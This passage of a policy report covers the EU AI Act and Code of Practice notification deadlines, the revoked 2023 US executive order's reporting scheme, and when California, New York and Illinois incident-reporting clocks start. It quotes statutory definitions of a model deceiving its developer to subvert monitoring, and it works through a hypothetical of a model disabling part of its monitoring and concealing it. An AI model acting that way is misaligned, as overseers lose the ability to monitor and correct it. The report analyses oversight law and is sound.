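If the Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that the provider has not reported, it can designate the model as such under Article 52(1). The provider's duties then date back to when the model first had high-impact capabilities, so withholding notice does not postpone them. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify it.

The Commission can also designate a model that never met the condition but has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider of such a model has no duty to notify, and its extra duties start only when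 the Commission informs it of the decision. Designation is the main safeguard against the distillation gap. A small model with the abilities of a much larger one, or with tens of millions of users, could qualify whatever its training compute.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated on these criteria can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

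Designation depends on the Commission finding the model. A popular product is easy to notice, but it is much harder to work out how much compute went into it, and an unreleased model may leave no public trace. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026. It seems unlikely that they could search systematically for unreported models as well as examine the ones they know about.

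### From the notice to the release

Article 52 sets no further dates between the notice and the model's release, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does for the companies that have signed it. It sets separate deadlines for a company's safety framework, which describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and for the model report, which covers a single model.

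The company must confirm its framework by four weeks after the notice or two weeks before release, whichever comes first, and the AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation. The two-week limit matters mainly when a company notifies late in development. If it sent its notice three weeks before release, it would have one week to confirm the framework. A company that already has a framework from an earlier model may need only to update it.

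The model report, due by the time of release, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. In that case, it must supply an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the full evaluation results, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

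The table applies these deadlines to the 20,000-chip example, with a release on 1 September 2027 and ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Clock starts at the planning estimate | Clock starts at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 4 January | 15 February |
| Last day for the notice | 18 January | 1 March |
| Last day to confirm the framework | 15 February | 29 March |
| Last day to give the AI Office the framework | 22 February | 5 April |
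| Model report due | 1 September | 1 September |
| Full model report, with the longest permitted delay | 22 September | 22 September |

An early notice brings the framework forward by six weeks but does not change when the model report is due. Suppose one of the developer's lighter evaluations shows on 1 May that the half-trained model can already break into well-defended computer systems. The AI Office would have known since January that the model was coming, and since February how the company manages risk in general. But the company could keep the result to itself until 1 September, four months later, or until 22 September if the AI Office had allowed the delay.

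A company might have to notify the AI Office sooner. Under the Code, it must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, and a material change in a model's capabilities can be such a ground. If the company then updates the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of that version being confirmed. However, a company that had planned for the capability could conclude that its framework was still adequate, and it would then have nothing to send.

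After release, a company must update the model report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or abilities. Samwald and colleagues ask for the update "within a reasonable amount of time", and the company must get it to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it. If the company is making the change itself, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, except for a model that hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed.

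### The Digital Omnibus, the threshold review and the public list

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, did not change the two-week deadline. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels the passages that the Omnibus amended, and none of them are in Articles 51 or 52. In the essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the package's changes were mostly cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

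The same text still has the 10^25 threshold, which the Commission has been reviewing. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude many smaller models from the notification requirement but would barely affect the deadline for the largest ones. In the 20,000-chip example, the model would cross the threshold on 25 June instead of 15 February. The planning estimate of 1.04 × 10^26 would still exceed the threshold, so on the Commission's reading the notice would still be due by 18 January.

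Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first version, and the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined even to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Without a list, researchers and competitors who suspect that a model is above the threshold cannot check whether its provider has notified the Commission.

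## What the 2023 US executive order required

The United States required reports on large training runs before the EU did. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and within three months the Department of Commerce was sending companies compulsory questions about their models. Companies had to report safety test results as well as information about their training runs, which is more than the EU's notice requires. The scheme lasted until January 2025.

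### Section 4.2(a) of the order

Presidents generally need authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president, among other things, require companies to supply information that bears on national defence. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. These would come from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

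The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, and the European Commission takes the same position in the EU.

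Nobody can test an untrained model for these abilities, so the order set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute for most models;
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- for clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

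The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone design a pathogen.

Developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they secured them. Finally, they had to report how the model had performed in red-team tests and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

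Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis" but set no filing dates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed dates in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in the Federal Register in 2024.

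A company would first have checked whether it had any "applicable activities", meaning training runs of more than 10^26 operations, or computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading its machines over several sites. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models. The rule covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States.

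The 10^26-operation threshold applied to a training run, whereas the state laws add up all stages of a model's training. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run reached the threshold. BIS defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, which leaves unclear whether the two stages were one run or two.

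A company with applicable activities would have had to email BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year. Each notification would have had to list the activities planned for the following six months.

BIS would then have sent questions on the order's three subjects and any other safety or national security concerns. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notification or answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a revised version, and another 14 each time BIS was still not satisfied. The company would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for longer. BIS set itself no deadline for sending any of these questions.

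After filing a notification, a company with no further applicable activities would still have had to send BIS a statement saying so on each of the next seven quarterly dates. If its last notification was in April 2026, for example, the statements would have run from July 2026 to January 2028. They would have helped officials distinguish a company with no large training runs from one that had forgotten to file.

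### A training run planned for the spring

If the rule had taken effect and a developer had decided in August 2025 to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 April 2026, the government would first have heard of the run on 15 October 2025, 168 days before it began. The table assumes that BIS replied within about a week at each step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Notification due, covering plans up to 15 April 2026 |
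| 20 October | BIS sends its questions |
| 19 November | Answers due (30 days) |
| 26 November | BIS says the answers are incomplete |
| 10 December | Revised answers due (14 days) |
| 17 December | BIS asks for clarification |
| 24 December | Clarification due (7 days) |
| 15 January 2026 | Next quarterly notification due |
| 1 April 2026 | Training starts |

If the developer had instead planned to start on 1 May, the run would have fallen outside the six months covered by the October notification, and the developer would have notified BIS on 15 January, 106 days before the start. A developer that planned far enough ahead would always have given between three and six months' notice. The EU's two-week notice could arrive even earlier if the developer estimated the compute in August.

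A weakness of the schedule would have been that a company could start training before it had to report its plans. A company that decided on 16 January to start training on 1 February would not have had to file until 15 April, 73 days into the run.

Dangerous test results could also have taken months to reach the government. If the developer had found on 20 July 2026 that its model could break into well-defended computer systems, its next notification would have been due on 15 October. If BIS had sent questions that day, the answers would have been due on 14 November, 117 days after the discovery. This assumes that the developer had another large run or cluster to report. If it didn't, the text of the regulation required only a statement that it had no applicable activities, and a test is not an applicable activity. In its explanation of the rule, BIS described these statements more broadly,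 as confirming that there were no "additions, updates, or changes" to the last report. New test results would surely count as a change, but a final rule would have needed to make that explicit.

### Objections and replies

Critics questioned whether the Defense Production Act could support the scheme. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that concerns about broad social harms such as discrimination and job losses drove the order, yet its testing and reporting requirements rested on a Cold War national defence law.

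BIS argued in its proposal that manufacturers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and whether an adversary could use them. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industrial base. This is a good argument for a survey of which companies are building which models. It is a weaker one for permanent quarterly reporting on whether a model can copy itself, although the armed forces would want to know that before relying on a model.

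Another objection was that the order would burden the industry. Donald Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal it because it "hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The law firm Covington pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, because they applied only to models that posed a serious risk and met the technical thresholds. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well resourced, and that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even ten times as many hours would have cost little compared with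 a 10^26 training run.

Like later thresholds, the order's compute threshold could be criticized for measuring a model's size rather than its danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further, arguing that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. BIS's proposal partly addressed the criticism by using compute only to choose which companies to question, then asking them what their models could do. The order also required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

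Another worry was security, because a collection of the leading companies' training plans and security measures would be an obvious target for foreign spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

### What Commerce collected before the revocation

Without waiting for the rule, Commerce's BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. By September it had initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS treated the answers as confidential, so the public cannot tell how useful they were or whether any company disclosed a dangerous capability.

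Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only changes to their answers. But the quarterly filings never began. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as not finalised. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. The revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect the reports and removed the proposed rule's main purpose. It did not amend the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach.

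### Federal arrangements in December 2026

No federal rule now requires a developer to notify the government of a large training run or a dangerous capability. The main substitute is a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

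The developer chooses whether to ask for this assessment, and the 30 days are counted back from a planned release. A company that kept a model for its own use would have no release date to count from.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the scheme over concerns that it could blunt America's lead in AI. Review under that draft was probably voluntary, as it is under the final order. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR compared them in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences: the final order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the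 officials consulted. A change from mandatory to voluntary review would have been more notable than either. The final order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration settled the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at a White House meeting in early August (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), but did not publish them. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. Earlier agreements that gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also left out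 some frontier companies.

How voluntary the scheme is in practice is debatable. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these interventions amount to licensing without authority from Congress. Companies now have a strong reason to tell the government about a powerful model before they release it, but they still have no deadline for doing so. The events that led to the order began with Anthropic's own announcement of what Mythos could do.

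At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and to use independent auditors. A board-level committee at each company would review reports on the company's progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered.

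On 3 December the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed to set deadlines for four of the commitment's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors and also accepted deadlines for setting up internal safety controls.

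## Deciding when the clock starts

After the first strange log entry, a developer may need weeks to reach a firm conclusion that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start running at different points in that process.

### The wording of each law

A law can start the clock when an event happens (occurrence), or when the company knows it has happened (awareness), has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe it has happened (reasonable belief), or decides that it has happened (determination). The table quotes CounselStack's copy of the California law, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's bill and the European Commission's text of Article 52. The last row paraphrases the EU's Code of Practice.

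| Duty | What starts the clock | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | Awareness |
| New York, 72 hours | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois, 72 hours | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | Reasonable belief |
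| All three states, 24 hours | The developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Awareness |
| EU, two weeks, for compute | The requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met" | Occurrence or awareness |
| EU Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days, for incidents | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | Awareness |

A company cannot postpone a deadline that runs from the occurrence, but the deadline may pass before anyone knows there is something to report. If someone stole a model's weights on 1 March and the developer found out on 20 March, a 15-day limit would have expired on 16 March. The EU can use this standard for compute because providers can calculate compute in advance. California's SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days from "discovering" the incident, although a State Assembly committee analysis described it as 15 days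 "of the incident", which would be an occurrence standard.

SB 53 doesn't define "discover". A developer might discover an incident when it first notices the event, or only when it learns that the event was a critical safety incident. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) follows the second reading, describing California's law as requiring a report only when an incident had definitively taken place. Cal OES used similar wording in a 2021 proposal that companies report significant chemical releases immediately "upon discovery", according to Downey Brand's *CalOES Proposes Rules to Clarify California Release Reporting Requirements*. A chemical spill is usually obvious once someone sees it, but a model's deception may look like a software fault for days.

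Reasonable belief depends on the facts a company has, whatever it concludes from them. Postponing a meeting to discuss those facts therefore doesn't delay the deadline, but failing to look for facts in the first place might. None of the three state laws sets a time limit for examining a suspicious log.

The company has the most control over the deadline if the clock starts when it determines that a model has crossed the threshold. If the responsible committee meets once a month, the clock could start a month after the evidence was complete, and it never starts if the committee never decides.

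New York and Illinois use reasonable belief as the trigger for reporting ordinary incidents, but use "discovers" for the 24-hour duty, which covers incidents that put lives at immediate risk. The more urgent duty may therefore require more certainty than the less urgent one. Both states probably copied the wording from California's text, which has the same sentence.

The AI Act requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify when the clock starts. Under the Code of Practice, it starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a power grid failed on Monday and the developer learned on Friday that attackers had used its model, its two days to report would start on Friday.

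### Whose knowledge counts

The duties fall on the developer, usually a company, which learns things through its staff. None of the state laws specifies which employees' knowledge counts. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, if it is relevant to those jobs. The clock could therefore start when an engineer who monitors models learns of a problem, even before any manager hears about it, but probably not when a salesperson overhears a rumour. Illinois's whistleblower protections define "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Regulators could reasonably start with the same group when deciding whose knowledge counts.

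Sometimes no single employee has all the facts. One engineer may know that a model hid a file transfer, while another knows from tests that the file would help the model carry out a major cyberattack. A court would have to decide whether the company had "learned" enough once both engineers knew their parts, or only when someone put the facts together. The later date would reward companies whose teams don't talk to each other.

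Automated monitoring raises a similar problem. If a system flags a log on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the developer probably learned of the event, in the ordinary sense, on Monday. But a company that built a system to catch such events would struggle to justify leaving its warnings unread for two weeks.

New York's law doesn't specify who makes the "determination" either. The determination could be an engineer's written conclusion or a vote by a senior committee. The company's procedures would probably influence which one counts, so the company has a reason to reserve the decision for a body that rarely meets.

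### How New York ended up with two starting points

New York's wording resembles that of SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's SB 53. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident or developing a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, had the same two starting points, with the second defined as "learning facts sufficient" for a reasonable belief.

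Plural Policy's *S 6953* records that both houses passed an amended version on 12 June. The New York State Senate's text of that version kept the two starting points and added the state's homeland security division as a recipient alongside the Attorney General.

Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a near copy of SB 53, including its 15-day deadline. According to City & State, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

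Hochul's signing memo of 19 December instead described a requirement to report within 72 hours of a company "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, and did not mention reasonable belief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, which quotes the memo, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) both gave the determination as the only starting point. A compliance team that still relies on these early accounts could start counting too late.

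The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law in March 2026 and includes both starting points. It replaced "learning of the safety incident" with the memo's "determination" and kept the legislature's words about reasonable belief. This looks like a compromise in which each side kept the one it preferred, and nobody specified which would prevail if they fell on different dates.

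### Whether New York's "or" means the earlier date

Section 1422 requires a developer to report within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief "or" within 72 hours of making a determination. The developer will usually have those facts first. Read literally, the section lets it comply by meeting either deadline, so it could wait for its committee to make the determination.

The main argument against this reading is that it would make the words about reasonable belief almost pointless. Courts generally try to give every part of a law some effect, and legislators had negotiated to keep these words. Waiting for a committee would also defeat the purpose of timely reporting, which the findings in S. 8828 describe as "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of ongoing and emerging risks.

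A developer could reply that counting from the earlier date makes the word "determination" almost pointless, because a company will nearly always have the facts before it determines that an incident occurred. The word would still matter in a few cases, such as when a committee concludes that there was an incident from evidence too weak to convince an outsider, or when the Attorney General can prove when the committee decided but not when the company learned the facts.

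The developer's better argument is that the drafters knew how to require the earlier of two dates and did not do so for incidents. Elsewhere in the same law, they required companies to renew their disclosure statements every two years or after certain changes, "whichever occurs earlier". The governor's memo also supports the developer, but it is an unreliable guide to the final text. It promised a clause allowing companies to describe the limits of their knowledge when an outsider had modified their model, and Section 1422 doesn't contain it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw that clause as a way to soften companies' liability.

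The clock probably starts on the earlier date, but the question is open enough that New York's new office should settle it before the first dispute. Illinois avoided the question by leaving out the determination.

### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose a frontier model in internal use switches off part of its monitoring on day 1 and conceals this. On day 4 an automated system flags gaps in the logs, and an engineer starts investigating. By day 10 the engineer's team has evidence that the model deceived the company in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's safety committee meets on day 18 and determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

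| If the clock starts on | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4, flagged logs | Day 19 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Day 10, facts supporting a reasonable belief | Day 25 | Day 13 | Day 13 |
| Day 18, committee determination | Day 33 | Day 21 | Does not apply |

California's deadline shifts by 14 days depending on what "discovering" means, which is almost as long as the period the law allows. California gives developers five times as long as New York does, but its deadline on the strictest reading falls two days before New York's on the most lenient reading.

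Day 25 seems the best answer for California. On day 4 the company had found only gaps in its logs, which could have had many causes. By day 10 it knew the facts that made the event a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't mention a formal decision.

Under Illinois's reasonable-belief standard, a developer can't push back the deadline by delaying its decision, but it can by delaying its investigation. If the committee had put off its meeting until day 40, the latest possible deadlines would have moved to day 55 in California and day 43 in New York, while Illinois's would still have been day 13. But if the engineer had been too busy to open the logs until day 30, and the investigation had still taken six days, the facts would have come in on day 36 and the Illinois deadline would have been day 39.

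### Two tested comparisons: data breaches and securities

Regulators in other fields have faced both kinds of delay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming "aware" of a personal data breach to notify its regulator. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers an organisation aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (Guidelines 9/2022). The organisation may investigate a first warning for a short period without counting as aware, but it must start investigating promptly.

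In one of the Board's examples, an organisation loses a USB stick holding unencrypted data. It counts as aware when it realises the stick is missing, even though it may never learn whether anyone read the data. In the AI example, this approach would probably start the clock on day 10, as in Illinois. The company would also have to show that it began investigating promptly on day 4 and that six days was a reasonable time to take. If an engineer had left the logs unopened until day 30, the company would not have gained an extra 26 days.

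A regulator may start the clock before the company responsible for notifying it learns of the problem, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission did in a 2020 decision on Twitter. Twitter's Irish company was responsible for European users' data and relied on its American parent, Twitter Inc., to process it. By 3 January 2019, staff at the parent had recognised a bug as a possible data breach, but they failed to follow the procedure for telling the Irish company's data protection officer, who found out on 7 January. The Irish company notified the Commission the next day. The Commission decided that the company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, so its notice was late, and fined it €450,000 for this and for documenting the breach poorly. An AI developer that splits its work between affiliates could face the same argument, although American courts would not have to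 follow the Irish decision.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose a determination standard for its 2023 rule on cyberattacks. The rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose an attack after determining that it was material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To stop companies from putting off the decision, the SEC required them to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident".

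The SEC's explanation of the rule gave two examples of unreasonable delay: deliberately postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time its members normally need to convene, and changing procedures during an attack to allow more time to assess it. In the AI example, the eight days between the facts and the committee's decision might be acceptable if the committee normally took that long to convene, but a wait until day 40 would be much harder to defend. New York's law does not prohibit unreasonable delay in making a determination, so if its "or" allows the later date, nothing in Section 1422 limits how late a determination can be.

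Experience with the SEC's rule also suggests that starting the clock late doesn't prevent early reports. Some companies reported attacks under the form's item for material ones before they had decided whether the attacks were material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to use a different item for these early reports, so that investors could tell them apart from reports of attacks already judged material.

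### Early or late

The main argument for starting the clock later is that most warnings are false alarms. Suppose a developer's monitoring system checks ten million sessions a month and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That makes 1,000 false alarms, perhaps alongside one real incident or none. If companies had to report every flag, officials would have little chance of noticing a real incident.

Starting the clock early doesn't necessarily force companies to report false alarms, because the duty applies only to actual incidents. Staff could rule out most false alarms within 15 days of the first flag, but with only 72 hours they would often have to report while still unsure. A short deadline therefore works better if the clock starts later, such as when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and a long one if it starts earlier. California's 15-day period would be quite demanding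 if it ran from the first flag, but is generous if it runs from a committee's decision.

Companies also want time to contain a problem before they have to explain it, because the same engineers may be needed for both jobs and because news of a theft might prompt the thief to copy or sell the model quickly. The risk of a leak is a stronger argument against public disclosure, which the SEC requires, than against the states' rules, since all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The first report is also short. It must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it.

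Two provisions reduce the risk to a developer of reporting too early. It can amend its report later, and the laws' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But amending is optional (a developer "may" file an amended report), so a developer could send regulators a vague account within 72 hours and never complete it.

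On the other hand, a model that has escaped its controls can do a lot of damage in a week, and an early report lets an agency warn other developers whose systems may have the same weakness. A company also has a conflict of interest in deciding when it has an incident, because the decision may lead to an investigation or delay a product. Starting the clock when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and requiring it to examine serious warnings promptly, would allow time to check false alarms without leaving the date up to the company. Illinois starts the clock at reasonable belief, but none of the states imposes the duty to examine warnings.

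### Proving the date

Whichever standard applies, an official has to establish when the company met it, and the states' forms won't show that. All three laws require the form to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it. In the example, a report that reached Cal OES on day 30 would give day 1 as the date of the incident. The agency could not tell from those two dates whether the company discovered the incident on day 10 and reported late, or on day 18 and reported on time.

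The laws list what the reporting mechanism must include, but they don't appear to stop agencies from asking for more. Three further dates would be enough for most cases: the date of the first warning, the date staff had the main facts, and the date of any formal decision.

Until then, the evidence would have to come from the company's own records. Monitoring logs would show when the system raised its warning, and engineers' tickets and messages would show when someone read it and what they thought it meant. Committee minutes would record the date of a determination. If the company's lawyers ran the investigation, the company might be able to withhold some internal discussions as legally privileged, though not the underlying facts.

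The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach so that the regulator can check compliance. The reporting provisions of the three state laws contain no such requirement. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for five years after a model was no longer deployed. These records could have helped show when a company learned that its model was dangerous, but the March 2026 amendments dropped the requirement.

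A large developer's safety framework may partly fill the gap. It must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and New York can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. If a company committed in its framework to have staff review serious warnings within two days and a committee meet within five, New York could enforce those deadlines, and missing them would be evidence of delay. But a company could instead write a slow procedure or leave out time limits.

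Employees' complaints may be clearer evidence of when a company learned the facts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee used this process on day 11 to describe what the investigation had found, the company would struggle to argue that it had not learned the facts until day 18.

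## Reporting a critical safety incident to California, New York and Illinois

The deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so a developer must first decide whether an event qualifies. All three states define the term in the same words, and the definition excludes many events that most people would consider serious.

### The four kinds of incident

New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists four kinds of incident, which are the same in California and Illinois:

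- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

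An injury doesn't have to be severe to count. For example, a developer must report losing control of its model if one person breaks a wrist as a result. Damage to property matters only for catastrophic risks, where the threshold is $1 billion. If a developer lost control of a model and it destroyed $900 million of a bank's data without hurting anyone, the developer would therefore probably not have to report it. Lost data counts towards the $1 billion because the laws define property as "tangible or intangible", but Illinois excludes falls in the value of shares.

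None of the laws defines "loss of control". The term would clearly cover a model that was running factory machinery, kept running it after an operator ordered it to stop, and burned a worker. It probably doesn't cover a model that gave a patient bad medical advice, since nobody had lost control of the model.

Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require a victim, but it must meet several other conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer or openly ignoring an instruction isn't enough. It must also be getting around the developer's controls or monitoring.

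The exception for tests is sensible, because developers who study deception provoke it on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful experiment. But it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so it doesn't seem to apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills. This could matter for the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity capabilities at the time (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

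The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the laws don't specify what to compare the risk with. If it is compared with the developer's latest risk assessment, a company that already expected its model to deceive it could argue that another instance of deception showed no increase. That would excuse the companies with the most worrying models from reporting. It would make more sense to compare the risk with that of a model that doesn't deceive its developer.

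All of this applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage, but don't require, frontier developers to report similar incidents with their smaller models. New York's law has no such provision.

### Three invented cases

If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers on 1 March 2027 and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states. The weights may be worth more than $1 billion, but a catastrophic risk has to involve an action by the model, such as a cyberattack, and here a person stole the weights.

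The 24-hour duty to warn an authority of imminent danger wouldn't apply either, even if the thief had threatened to use the model in an attack the next day. That duty covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only when it results in an injury. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, but these laws wouldn't require that.

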